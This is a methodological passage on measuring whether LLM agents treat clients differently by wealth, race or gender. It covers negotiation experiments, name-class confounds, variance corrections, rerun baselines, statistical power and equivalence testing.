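To tell which side gave way in a negotiation, researchers need the *concession path*, the sequence of offers each side makes, and not just the final price. In *Cross-Lingual Persona Effects in LLM Negotiation*, Eom and Khandwekar (2026) recorded these paths for Gemini 3.6 Flash, a far newer model than those in the language games. Two copies of the model bargained over 12 listings, including cars, bicycles and phones, from a set of Craigslist negotiations. Along with each message, the agents had to give an action and, where relevant, a price, so the researchers didn't have to infer offers from the text.

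The agents bargained in English or Korean. The buyer was cooperative, headstrong or had no assigned personality, and half of the sellers were also told "You need the cash quickly." Three runs for each combination made 432 negotiations, of which 430 were usable. The agents reached a deal 77.3 percent of the time in Korean and 52.5 percent in English.

Eom and Khandwekar measured each side's concession as the distance between its first and last offers. Their unit is the distance between the buyer's and seller's private target prices, so a bicycle and a car count equally. The measures fit together as follows:

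$$\text{final gap} = \text{opening gap} - \text{buyer's concession} - \text{seller's concession}$$

The seller always opened at the listing price. Buyers opened 0.024 units higher in Korean, a negligible difference, and then conceded 0.086 less than in English. Sellers conceded 0.349 more. Together, these changes should bring the two sides closer by

$$0.024 - 0.086 + 0.349 = 0.287$$

which matches the measured 0.286 apart from rounding. The sellers' extra concessions therefore account for the whole change. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Qwen3.7 Flash, sellers again conceded more in Korean, but only by 0.121 units.

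Another advantage of paths is that they include failed negotiations, which have no final price. In one English condition, only 4 of 36 negotiations ended in a deal. Most of the others failed because the buyer treated its target price as an absolute limit and walked away.

With cooperative buyers, however, 142 of the 144 negotiations ended in a deal, so comparing their prices is reasonably safe. These are the average prices, where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the seller's:

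| Language | Seller has no urgent need | Seller needs cash quickly |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Korean | 0.70 | 0.43 |

If a bicycle's buyer aimed for $100 and its seller for $200, an English-speaking seller would get about $194 without an urgent need and $175 with one. In Korean, the price would drop from $170 to $143. Each average covers only 12 listings with three runs each, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but the price falls in both languages.

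Of these experiments, this one comes closest to varying a person's financial circumstances, but it isn't a clean swap. The instruction was part of the seller's own role, so the model was playing someone short of money, and it gave the seller a reason to accept less. A good human agent might advise a client who needs money today to take a lower offer. Holding out can also leave both sides worse off. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between simulated firms and found that delay destroyed 21 to 34 percent of the available surplus, depending on how patient the firms were. A stated income of $28,000 would be a fairer cue than an urgent need for cash, because it doesn't imply that the agent should hurry.

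The size of an agent's concessions can mislead researchers who look at it alone. An agent buying a hatchback that opens at $14,200 and settles at $14,300 has conceded only $100. One that opens at $13,000 and settles at $13,900 has conceded $900 but bought the same car for $400 less. Researchers have to compare the opening offer, each later offer and the final price.

The client's bargaining position matters too. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025) introduced measures of when agents concede and how rigidly they hold their positions, and found that models bargained mostly the same way whether their leverage was strong or weak. Such an agent could make the same concessions for every client and still fail those with the leverage to demand more.

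### Agents that have a client

Some newer experiments have agents represent someone, but they don't vary who that person is. *SovereignNegotiation-Bench* (2026) contains 252 situations in which an agent bargains for a user, including car purchases, rent renewals and salary negotiations. Each type of situation specifies what the two sides are negotiating and whether a higher or lower figure is better for the user. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (2026), the agent's client is a second language model with private preferences, and the researchers vary whether the client is present. The researchers also forbid the client to turn a target into an absolute limit, the mistake that ended many of the English negotiations in Eom and Khandwekar's experiment.

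Imas and his co-authors went further in their Camry experiment by having agents represent real people, but they deliberately withheld those people's identities. To turn either of the newer set-ups into a principal swap, researchers would need to add one sentence about the client to the agent's prompt, such as "Your client earns $28,000 a year", and change only the income between runs.

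## What else does a name or a wealth cue tell the model?

The sentence "Your client earns $400,000 a year" states one fact, but it can also change what the model assumes about the client's tastes, deadlines and spending limit. A name can suggest even more. If an agent gets a worse deal for Lakisha than for Emily, it may be responding to race, or to the social class, age or neighbourhood that it associates with each name. Lakisha gets the worse deal whatever the cause, but the experimenter doesn't know which association produced it and so doesn't know what to fix.

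### Names and social class

Fryer and Levitt (2003), in *The Causes and Consequences of Distinctively Black Names*, examined records of more than 16 million births in California between 1961 and 2000. In the 1960s, Black and White parents chose fairly similar names. Within seven years in the early 1970s, the typical name of a Black girl born in a segregated area went from twice as common among Black children as among White children to more than twenty times as common. By the 1980s and 1990s, distinctively Black names had become increasingly associated with young, poor, unmarried mothers with little education. Such a name is therefore a clue to a person's age and family income as well as their race.

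Two names can signal race equally well but differ greatly in the class they suggest. In New York birth records, about 92 percent of both the boys named DaQuan and the boys named Jabari had Black mothers. But only 12.8 percent of the DaQuans' mothers had any college education, compared with 56.8 percent of the Jabaris'. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) used these records to choose names for a survey of 7,881 Americans. Respondents were less likely to perceive a name as Black if it was favoured by educated Black mothers (such as Jalen or Nia) than if it was favoured by less educated ones (such as DaShawn or Tanisha).

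Experimenters who pick the names that people most reliably recognise as Black will tend to pick names that also suggest a poorer family. Salinas and colleagues chose their 40 names this way, using Gaddis's research. When the models they tested suggested offering less for a bicycle if the seller had a Black-sounding name, the models may have been responding partly to class.

Stating a person's education doesn't fully remove the social class signal in their name. In *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022) ran five surveys with 11,530 respondents, who generally associated Black and Hispanic names with less education and lower incomes than White names. When one survey included the person's degree, respondents still placed people with Black names in a lower social class than people with White names and the same degree, although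 the difference was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

Researchers disagree about how much the class signals in names matter for experiments on people. Bertrand and Mullainathan found little evidence that employers inferred class from the names on their résumés. Butler and Homola tested this with many aliases in *An empirical justification for the use of racially distinctive names*, and Crabtree and colleagues cite their work as evidence that class signals do not drive people's responses. But Gaddis argues in a later paper that the mixing of race and class casts doubt on thousands of experiments.

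Both sides could be right, since people can notice class without acting on it. A purchasing agent has more reason to act on it, because class suggests how much a client can spend. Most of the agents tested recommend more expensive options to wealthier users. Fryer and Levitt argue that names matter much less once people know the person, but an agent may have only a name and a request to go on.

### How equal treatment can look unequal

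Even a cue that signals only race can mislead an experimenter when the outcome is yes or no. The economists James Heckman and Peter Siegelman made this criticism of hiring experiments in 1993, and Neumark sets out the argument formally in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies* (2012).

Suppose an employer gives every applicant a score. Part of it comes from the résumé, which the experimenter has made identical for both groups. The rest comes from qualities that the résumé doesn't show, such as reliability. The employer calls back anyone whose total score exceeds a threshold, which is the same for both groups, and believes that the hidden qualities are equally good on average in both. The only difference is that the employer believes they vary more in one group. If *s* is the expected score, *t* the threshold and σ the standard deviation of the hidden qualities, then

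$$P(\text{callback}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s - t}{\sigma}\right)$$

where Φ gives the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. The table shows the callback rates when the standard deviation is 1 in one group and 1.5 in the other.

| Expected score | Callback rate, σ = 1 | Callback rate, σ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 below the threshold | 15.9% | 25.2% |
| At the threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% |
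| 1 above the threshold | 84.1% | 74.8% |

An applicant with a weak résumé gets a callback only if their hidden qualities are unusually good, and an applicant with a strong résumé misses out only if theirs are unusually bad. Both extremes are more common in the group whose hidden qualities vary more. An experimenter who sends out weak résumés will therefore conclude that the employer favours that group, while one who sends out strong résumés will conclude the opposite.

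Unequal variation can also hide real discrimination. If the employer deducted half a point from everyone in the more varied group, its callback rate for weak résumés would fall from 25.2 to 15.9 percent, exactly matching the other group's. Heckman (1998) warns in *Detecting Discrimination* that audits can produce both errors.

Gaebler and colleagues found a pattern of this kind when GPT-3.5 rated 801 real applicants for teaching jobs from 1 to 5. Black and Hispanic applicants would have passed more often than White applicants if the school had required a 5, but less often if it had also accepted a 4. More varied ratings among minority applicants would produce such a reversal, though the estimates are imprecise and the applicants' qualifications may also have differed between groups.

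The same problem can arise when an agent accepts or rejects an offer on a client's behalf. The hidden part of the score is then the model's assumptions about the client, which can vary from run to run. If the hidden part follows a symmetric bell curve, unequal variation can move a rate closer to 50 percent or further away, but not across it. Unequal variation alone therefore can't explain why GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of sponsored recommendations rose from 10 to 70 percent between the two poorest users in Maier and colleagues' experiment, though it could explain the smaller rises among richer users.

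### Neumark's correction

Neumark's solution is to send employers both weak and strong résumés from each group. In the example, a résumé two points better raises the callback rate from 15.9 to 84.1 percent in one group, but only from 25.2 to 74.8 percent in the more varied group. On the bell curve, those rates correspond to moves from −1 to 1 and from −0.67 to 0.67, respectively. The first move is 1.5 times as large as the second (2 ÷ 1.33), which is the ratio of the two standard deviations. Multiplying the more varied group's positions by 1.5 gives −1 and 1, the same as the other group's, so the employer treats the groups equally.

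The method also detects the half-point deduction. With that deduction, the more varied group's callback rates would be 15.9 and 63.1 percent, which correspond to −1 and 0.33. The ratio is again 1.5, so the corrected positions are −1.5 and 0.5, each half a point below the other group's.

The correction assumes that a better résumé adds the same number of points in both groups. If an employer gives Black applicants less credit for the same qualification, researchers using the correction can mistake this for greater variation in those applicants' hidden qualities. They can partly check for this by varying several qualifications, because greater variation should weaken the effect of each one by the same proportion. The correction also assumes that the hidden qualities follow a bell curve.

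Neumark applied the correction to Bertrand and Mullainathan's data, in which better résumés helped applicants with White-sounding names more. In his main estimates, the standard deviation was 1.15 to 1.37 times as large for Black applicants, though he could not rule out that the two were equal. The correction raised the estimated penalty for a Black name from about 3 percentage points in the callback rate to between 5.4 and 8.6 points. It also raised the standard error from less than 1 point to about 4, so the corrected estimates are much less precise.

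### Average prices avoid most of the problem

An average price doesn't have this weakness, because it doesn't depend on how much the offers vary. The $400 gap in the hatchback example would be the same whether the prices varied by $50 or by $500. Neumark makes the same point about wage offers and price quotes for cars. Heckman and Siegelman's criticism therefore doesn't apply to the average flight prices and salary targets in the experiments described earlier.

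The problem returns if the experimenter averages only completed deals. Suppose sellers' final offers average $14,000 for both rich and poor users, and the agent rejects any offer above $14,500. If the standard deviation is $500 for poor users and $750 for rich ones, the agent completes 84.1 percent of deals for poor users and 74.8 percent for rich users. The poor users pay about $13,860 on average and the rich users about $13,680. The experimenter would find a gap of $180 even though the offers were equally good on average. Recording the final offers in failed negotiations too would prevent this mistake.

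Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) describe a method in *A Cue's Hidden Price* that could help when the outcome has to be a yes or a no. They showed models two matched products and added a sales claim, such as "Only a few left in stock", to one of them. They then raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six sets of claims had each won at least 95 percent of choices at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6 to 21.4 percent. In a principal swap, the experimenter could raise the price of the hatchback until the agent accepted it half the time for rich users, do the same for poor users, and compare the two prices. Unequal variation has no effect when the acceptance rate is one half, as the middle row of the table shows.

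### What the model fills in

Average prices can still differ because the model makes different assumptions about rich and poor clients. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, demonstrated the problem by having GPT-4o mini play a customer deciding whether to buy one of 40 grocery products, each at 11 prices between zero and twice the usual price. They wanted to change only the price and see how purchases changed.

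To find out what else changed, they had the model fill in blanks in sentences, such as the price the customer had paid for the product last time. When the current price was higher, the model filled in a higher past price. It also assumed that a competing product cost more and that the product would keep longer. These things may well go together in ordinary shopping data, but in an experiment on people, the price on the screen can't change what a shopper has already paid.

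These assumptions may have distorted the model's choices. Among 991 human participants, purchases fell as the price rose. The model's purchases first rose and then fell, even when the researchers left out the price of zero.

A wealth cue can work in the same way. If the prompt gives the user's income but no deadline, the model may assume that a rich user is busy and wants the car quickly. It may also assume that this user has expensive tastes or a higher reservation price. Write *u* for the assumption, *c* for the cue and *x* for everything else in the run. The average outcome is then

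$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c, x] = \sum_u P(u \mid c, x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid c, u, x]$$

The experimenter keeps *x* the same, but the agent's probability of making each assumption can still change with *c*. Suppose the hatchback agent assumes the user is in a hurry in 60 percent of runs for rich users and 20 percent for poor ones, and pays $500 more whenever it makes that assumption. The assumption then accounts for (0.6 − 0.2) × 500 = $200 of the $400 gap. Other assumptions might account for some or all of the remaining $200.

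Gui and Toubia wanted to predict how real shoppers would behave, so an invented past price was an error in their simulation. But when an agent bargains for a rich client who doesn't mention a deadline, the client may really pay more because the agent assumes they are in a hurry. The $400 gap therefore still measures how the agent treats clients who tell it no more than that. Knowing the cause helps to choose a remedy. If the agent assumes that rich clients are in a hurry, the developer could train it to ask about deadlines, but this wouldn't help if the agent bargains less hard for them even when it knows they can wait.

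### Stating the missing facts

The most direct way to stop a model from guessing is to give it the facts. Salinas and colleagues tested this by asking a model how much to offer a named seller for a bicycle, a car or a house, using prompts with three levels of detail. For the car, one prompt gave no details, another gave the make, model and year, and a third also gave an estimated value, such as $15,000 for a 2015 Honda Accord.

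For bicycles and cars, a description narrowed the gap between sellers with black- and white-sounding names but often left a significant difference. For houses, a description created a racial gap where there had been none and reversed the gender gap. Some of GPT-4's answers included the explicit assumption that the white seller lived in a neighbourhood with a higher price per square foot. The description specified the house and the city but not the neighbourhood, which the model inferred from the seller's name.

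Adding an estimated value made the offers virtually identical across race and gender for all three items. The shopping agents responded similarly when a user set a $200 limit. But an estimated value both removes the need to guess what the car is worth and gives the model a number to base its answer on, and the experiment can't separate these effects. It also tested old models, and the names belonged to sellers, so newer agents might respond differently to information about their own clients.

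Stating facts can also change the behaviour the experimenter wants to measure. When Gui and Toubia specified a competing product's price, their simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and never otherwise. Real shoppers often don't notice the other price, or they care about something else. In another test, as the researchers increased the number of personal characteristics in the prompt from 14 to 30, the model's predictions became more accurate and then less so, possibly because it gave too much weight to details that people would ignore.

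Adding "The user is in no hurry" to both versions of the hatchback prompt could cause the same difficulty. It would remove the difference in assumed hurry, but the agent might hold out longer than it would for clients who don't mention time, and the experimenter would then be measuring an unusually patient agent. Running the experiment with and without the sentence would show how much the gap depends on it.

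### Other ways to find the cause

**Using many names** reduces sampling error and keeps one unusual name from determining the result, but it doesn't remove an association that most of the names share. If the experimenter ignores class when choosing names, a hundred distinctively Black names will still suggest a lower average class than a hundred distinctively White ones. Matching the names on the mothers' education would help, but the names that educated Black mothers favour are weaker signals of race. A small gap could then mean that the agent treats people equally or that it didn't infer race from the names.

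Gaebler and colleagues checked for this by asking the models to identify the race and gender of the invented applicants. In most cases, the answers matched the intended identity more than 90 percent of the time. Some of the less capable models refused or gave unusable answers, which the researchers counted separately.

**A factorial design** varies several traits independently, as Priyanshu and colleagues did with their 32 users. For the hatchback, the experimenter could combine each income with a stated deadline of two days or two months. If rich users still pay more than poor users with the same deadline, the model's assumptions about who is in a hurry can't fully explain the gap. Each additional two-valued trait doubles the number of versions, so ten such traits need 1,024. Some combinations, such as a large investment income and an eviction notice, will also be rare in real life, and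 a model may respond to their oddity.

**Asking the model what it assumed** takes much less work. The experimenter can give the same prompt to fresh copies of the model, so that the question doesn't affect the negotiation, and ask how soon the user needs the car and the most the user would pay. If the answers are the same for rich and poor users, those assumptions are less likely to explain the gap. If the answers differ, the assumptions are a possible cause that still needs testing. A model may invent a deadline only because it was asked for one, and its answers may not reflect what influenced its bargaining.

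Gui and Toubia favour telling the model about the experiment instead. They explained that the price was random, gave the range, and asked the model to predict the customer's response. This reduced prediction errors by 1 percent to more than 60 percent, depending on the model. It works for simulated shoppers because the researchers want an accurate prediction. In a principal swap, telling the agent that its client's income is random would reveal the test, which might change how the agent treats the client.

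### What changing only the cue leaves out

These remedies help explain a gap, but a swap can also miss unequal treatment altogether. Gaebler and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that deletes applicants' names and pronouns before rating them. It would pass a correspondence experiment because changing the names would have no effect, but it could still disadvantage a group through other information in the applications.

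In one study, hiding names and pronouns from GPT-3.5 barely changed the gaps in pass rates between groups of real applicants. Models could also infer race and gender accurately from the remaining text. The gaps don't prove that the ratings were biased, because the groups may have differed in qualifications. Comparing real applicants mixes justified differences between groups with unjustified ones. Changing only the name avoids this, but it leaves out everything that usually goes with the name.

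Gaebler and colleagues also caution that their findings may not apply to other tasks. The models they tested generally rated women and minority applicants moderately higher, and this pattern persisted when they reworded the instructions or replaced the school district with a mostly white one. But other studies had found disparities in the opposite direction. They therefore recommend a separate audit for each use of a model.

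For the same reason, a personal agent needs more than a test of names. If it ignores its user's name but bargains less hard for people who write in a particular dialect, swapping the names will show no gap. To find one, the experimenter would have to keep the request the same and change the dialect.

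## How can a real difference be told from random variation?

Before looking for the cause of a gap between rich and poor users, an experimenter has to check that the gap is larger than chance would produce, because two copies of an agent that work for the same person will also pay different prices. The basic check is a *same-principal rerun*, which repeats a run with nothing changed. Reruns measure only the variation that comes from the model's own randomness. A gap can also come from the names or tasks the experimenter happened to choose, and no number of reruns will reveal that.

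### Why identical prompts give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. It calculates a probability for every possible next token and draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks an unlikely token. In a negotiation, one different word in the opening message can lead to a different reply and a different final price.

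Runs of the same prompt often differ even at temperature 0, where the model always takes the most probable token. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports a test in which researchers sent a large Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers varied because a server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds up numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order gives a slightly different total, which is enough to change the choice between two almost equally probable tokens. When the researchers made the order independent of the number of requests, all 1,000 answers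 were identical.

Even if temperature 0 worked perfectly, it would be a poor choice for a principal swap. Suppose an agent has a 51 percent chance of accepting an offer for a rich user and a 49 percent chance for a poor one. At temperature 0, it would always accept for the rich user and never for the poor one. If the chances were 95 and 55 percent, it would always accept for both, and the test would miss a large difference. *GYROval* (2026) cites a similar warning by Miller, who showed in a true-or-false example that switching to temperature 0 can triple the variance of an estimate. Using the real service's temperature and averaging over many runs is safer.

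### Rerunning with the same principal

In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) measured how often medical agents reach different decisions when given the same case again. They gave six models the same 16 invented patients, in most cases ten times each, and compared every pair of runs on six yes-or-no decisions. The share of pairs that disagreed ranged from 2.5 percent for the most consistent model to 23.7 percent for the least consistent. It also varied by decision. Claude Haiku 4.5's runs disagreed in 2.2 percent of pairs on intensive care and 17.9 percent on caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which it had no criteria.

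Many audits report a *flip rate*, the share of decisions that change when the name or another cue changes. If the cue has no effect, the flip rate should equal the disagreement between reruns. But a real effect raises it surprisingly little. Let *p* be the probability that the agent accepts an offer for a poor user and *q* the probability for a rich one. Then

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{2p(1-p) + 2q(1-q)}{2} + (p-q)^2$$

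The fraction is the average disagreement between same-principal reruns, and only the last term comes from the cue. If the agent accepts 50 percent of offers for poor users and 60 percent for rich ones, reruns disagree 50 and 48 percent of the time, for an average of 49. Swapped pairs disagree 50 percent of the time, so a ten-point difference in acceptance raises the flip rate by one percentage point. An experimenter who reran only the poor user's version would compare 50 percent with 50 percent and find no difference.

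For this reason, Bellibatlu and colleagues warn that a flip rate no higher than the rerun rate is not evidence of fairness. The direction of the flips is much more informative. In the same example, the agent would accept only for the rich user in about 120 of 400 swapped pairs, and only for the poor user in about 80. If the cue had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur in about one in 200 experiments.

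Reruns also keep the wording the same, whereas a swap always changes some text, and models can react to almost any change. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, found that DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9 percent of its answers to medical exam questions when they switched the patient's gender and 14.1 percent when they only reworded a sentence. In a separate test of two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between reruns, but 12 of those 14 did not clearly exceed the effect of rewording.

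Other audits use controls that more closely resemble the swap. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) includes a version that replaces Keisha with Aaliyah, another name from the same gender and racial group, and *When Names Change Verdicts* (2026) replaces random words of the same length. In a principal swap, the experimenter could change the rich user's income from $400,000 to $410,000. If that moves the price as much as a change to $28,000 does, the agent isn't responding to wealth.

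Checking whether changes go in a consistent direction also helps distinguish a real difference from random variation. When Yang and colleagues asked a Qwen model whether the subject of a biography was a professor or a nurse, making the subject female changed the model's answer only 0.7 percentage points more often than rewording did. But it consistently shifted the model's probabilities away from "professor", cutting the odds of that answer by about 40 percent.

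### A name swap without a rerun

The second stage of Heierli and de Spindler's experiment shows how hard it is to interpret a result without reruns. In the first stage, three models wrote salary emails with no clear gender gap. In the second, each model judged its own emails, once with the original signature and once with a name of the other gender. It rated the email's professionalism, its warmth and the appropriateness of the salary request from 1 to 7, and recommended whether to proceed with the applicant, proceed with caution or stop.

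Average ratings hardly differed between women and men, but the recommendation changed in 16.3 percent of the 1,441 pairs (2.9 percent for Gemini, 21.9 percent for Claude and 24.1 percent for GPT). Heierli and de Spindler don't describe rerunning a model on the same email with the same name, so this figure mixes the effect of the name with chance. Chance alone could account for it, since 16.3 percent is well within the range that the medical agents produced when nothing was changed. The researchers call the rate statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.009, but don't specify what they compared it with or which gender the changes favoured. The result would be evidence of bias if they tested whether the changes favoured one gender, but not if they compared the rate with some fixed level of change.

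They do give the direction of the most extreme cases. In 225 pairs, all three ratings moved by at least three points. The version with the female name scored lower in 126 of them and the version with the male name in 99. A *sign test* asks how often chance would produce a split this uneven. If the name made no difference, each reversal would be equally likely to go either way, so the expected number against women would be 112.5, with a standard deviation of half the square root of 225, or 7.5. The result is

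$$z = \frac{126 - 112.5}{7.5} = 1.8$$

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.07 (0.08 by an exact calculation). This is a weak hint of bias against women, and even that may be generous, because the test treats the pairs as independent although they reuse the same few names. If 56 percent of such reversals really do go against women, as in this sample, an experiment would need about 545 of them to have a four-in-five chance of detecting it.

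GPT produced 224 of the 225 reversals. If each model judged a third of the pairs, as the overall rate implies, GPT reversed on nearly half of its pairs. A gender bias strong enough to move every rating by three points that often should push mostly in one direction, but the reversals barely leaned either way. The main cause seems more likely to be an unstable judge or a fault in how the scores were recorded. Rerunning GPT with the same names would show whether its ratings swing this widely even when the name doesn't change.

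### How many runs are enough?

For prices, reruns supply the standard deviation, which determines how many runs an experiment needs. Suppose an agent buys cars of various ages and conditions, and the final prices have a standard deviation (σ) of $1,500. The experimenter wants an 80 percent chance, or *power*, of detecting a true gap (Δ) of $100 at the usual 5 percent threshold. The number of runs for each kind of user is

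$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2\sigma^2}{\Delta^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84 \times 1{,}500^2}{100^2} \approx 3{,}530$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent threshold and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Because the formula squares the gap, detecting a $50 gap would take four times as many runs, while detecting the $400 gap in the hatchback example would take only about 220 runs per group.

Matching reduces the number. If the rich and the poor user's agents buy the same car from the same seller, an expensive car raises both prices and drops out of the difference between them. When the two prices in a pair have a correlation of 0.6, the experiment needs

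$$n_{\text{pairs}} = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 2\sigma^2(1 - 0.6)}{\Delta^2} \approx 1{,}410$$

pairs, or 2,820 runs in total instead of 7,060.

Some experimenters also try to match the randomness by giving both runs the same seed, the number that starts the model's random draws. In Young and Matthews's study of pain treatment, this made little difference for half of the set-ups that accepted a seed, including all of those in which the model reasoned at length before answering. Matching on the task is more dependable, provided the analysis also compares results on the same task. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, a test of reworded instructions seemed to show a racial difference of 0.32 points, because the Black names in the subset tested happened to be on lower-rated applications. The difference shrank to 0.01 when the researchers compared the same applications.

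### More runs can't replace more names

Extra runs reduce only the error that comes from the model's randomness. If Emily gets slightly better prices than Claire, and Greg slightly better ones than Todd, the gender gap also depends on which names the experimenter happened to choose. With *m* names per gender, a standard deviation of τ between names of the same gender, and *n* runs per gender, the standard error of the gap is

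$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{2\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}$$

As *n* grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, but the first stays the same. With four names per gender and a spread of $60 between names, the standard error can never fall below about $42. These are the values for unmatched runs with a standard deviation of $1,500:

| Names per gender | 3,530 runs per gender | 35,300 runs per gender | Unlimited runs |
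|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $55 | $44 | $42 |
| 40 | $38 | $18 | $13 |

Using ten times as many names reduces the error more than doing ten times as many runs, and it takes almost no extra effort. The calculation applies when the experimenter wants to draw conclusions about women and men in general. A claim about only those eight names wouldn't need the first term, but few readers would care about such a claim. An experiment that states incomes instead of using names has the same problem with its choice of amounts and wording.

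When only names signalled identity, one of the models Young and Matthews tested, Gemma 3 12B, seemed to rate white men's pain slightly lower than every other group's. They had used two white male names. On a ten-point scale, the other groups' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only white man in the experiment, they would have mistaken a quirk of one name for a difference between groups.

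The number of tasks limits an experiment in the same way. Runs that share a task tend to have similar results, which statisticians call *clustering*, so they provide less information than the same number of independent runs. Suppose an experiment has 20 tasks with 100 matched pairs each, and price differences from the same task have a correlation of just 0.05. The variance of the average price difference is then 1 + 99 × 0.05 = 5.95 times what it would be with independent pairs, so the 2,000 pairs provide about as much information as 336 independent pairs.

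A simple remedy is to average the results within each task and treat the task averages as the data. The sample size is then the number of tasks, which can be small. The first part of Young and Matthews' study had six patient cases. If the patient's identity made no difference, the average for each case would be equally likely to lean either way, and all six would lean the same way with a probability of 2 in 64. The smallest possible p-value was therefore 0.031, however many times the models answered. After correction for the seven comparisons in each set, no result could have been significant. The researchers relied on a second set of 50 cases instead.

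### Failed deals count too

Comparing only completed deals can create a false gap, as in the earlier hatchback example. It can also make the worse agent look better. Suppose a car is worth $20,000 to both of two buyers. One buyer's agent closes 90 percent of its deals, at an average of $19,000. The other's closes 60 percent, at an average of $18,700. Going by the completed deals, the second buyer gets better service, by $300. But a failed negotiation leaves a buyer with no surplus, so the averages over all runs are

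$$0.9 \times (20{,}000 - 19{,}000) = 900$$

$$0.6 \times (20{,}000 - 18{,}700) = 780$$

The second buyer is $120 worse off. At its current average price, their agent would have to close about 69 percent of its deals to make up the difference. That average may be lower only because the agent walks away from stubborn sellers.

Counting a failure as zero assumes that $20,000 is the buyer's true reservation price, which should already allow for the chance of finding another car. If the experimenter doesn't know that price, reporting the deal rate alongside the average price at least shows when a low average comes with a high failure rate.

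### Can the test detect anything?

An experiment may find no gap because the agent treats everyone equally, or because it can't respond to anything in its instructions. *LLM Rationalis?* provides an example of the second possibility. Two copies of a model bargained over a house. The seller would accept no less than $225,000, and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000. The researchers varied each side's bargaining power in six scenarios. A strong seller had a house in high demand and no reason to hurry, while a weak one wanted to sell "come what may" during a recession. A weak buyer had new children, a cramped flat and no other house in view.

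When the prompts included details about the house, GPT-4o mini's median price was $225,000 in all six scenarios. GPT-4.1 nano's was always close to $235,000. The median for o4-mini varied, but strong sellers got $226,300 and weak ones got $235,000, the opposite of what bargaining power should produce. GPT-4.1 mini adjusted sensibly for buyers, with strong ones paying $230,000 and weak ones $233,800, but its sellers got $232,500 whether strong or weak.

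If GPT-4o mini bargained for a rich buyer and a poor one in this set-up, both would probably pay $225,000. The experiment would show no gap, but it would be wrong to call the model fair, because a model that doesn't respond to a recession or a lack of alternatives is unlikely to respond to income. These four small models are old, and newer ones may respond to bargaining power much better, but an experimenter has to check whether they do.

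That check is a *positive control*, a change that ought to alter the outcome. In the hatchback example, the experimenter could tell the agent that another dealer has offered the same car for $13,500. If the price doesn't change, finding no wealth gap is very weak evidence of equal treatment. Results near a limit can also hide a difference. In Young and Matthews' larger set of cases, 9 of 17 model set-ups offered white men an opioid at least 95 percent of the time, which left almost no room for another group to receive more.

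The control should be about as large as the gap in question. Yang and colleagues checked their method by changing a patient's gender and asking, "Is this patient male?" Two models changed 87 and 96 percent of their answers, which shows only that the method can detect a very large effect. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* used a more demanding check, planting disparities of known size in the models' rankings. The analysis estimated a disparity of 0.50 positions as 0.48 and one of 0.10 as 0.08, but the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out zero. *AgentFairBench* (2026) also recovered a planted disparity in a pilot. Planting a disparity in the results tests only the statistical analysis, while changing the agent's prompt also tests the agent.

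### Showing that a gap is small

A result that is not statistically significant does not show that two groups get equal service, because a small experiment can miss a gap of $300. To support a claim of equality, the experimenter needs an *equivalence test*. The first step is to choose a margin, the largest gap that would be too small to matter. If the margin is $100, the test supports equality only when the 90 percent confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −$100 and +$100.

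Suppose the experiment in the earlier calculation for names, with 3,530 runs per gender, finds that women pay $30 more. With four names per gender, the standard error is $55 and the interval runs from about −$61 to $121, so a gap of more than $100 remains possible. With forty names per gender, the interval runs from −$33 to $93, and the experimenter can conclude that any gap is smaller than $100. Neither result is significantly different from zero, but only the second is evidence of roughly equal treatment.

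The conclusion of an equivalence test depends heavily on the margin. In Young and Matthews' larger set of cases, all 238 differences in pain ratings between white men and other groups were equivalent to zero within one point on the ten-point scale, and 237 were within a quarter of a point. For the rate at which the model offered an opioid, 229 of 238 differences were equivalent to zero within ten percentage points, but only 170 were within five. A reader who considers a difference of seven percentage points serious would find the five-point result much less reassuring.

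An experimenter should therefore set the margin before seeing the data, and base it on what would matter to the user. A margin of $100 may be reasonable for a car but far too large for a used bicycle. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* took its margins from an earlier study of charitable aid, in which models had rated Black applicants 0.090 points higher. In hiring, the new estimate was 0.047 points, and the test ruled out an advantage above 0.084. This narrowly excludes an effect as large as the earlier one, but a smaller effect remains possible.

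### Searching through many comparisons

Even if an agent treats everyone alike, 20 independent tests at the 5 percent threshold have a 64 percent chance of producing at least one false alarm. An experiment with 13 models, three tasks and several traits can easily involve hundreds of tests.

One remedy is to divide the threshold by the number of tests, which makes even one false alarm unlikely but can hide real gaps. Another is to control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false alarms among the results called significant. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 had p-values below 0.05. Whether any of these remained significant depended on the correction. None did when they controlled the false discovery rate across the whole study, but six did when they corrected only within each small set of comparisons. All six showed higher pain ratings or more opioid offers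 for Black patients.

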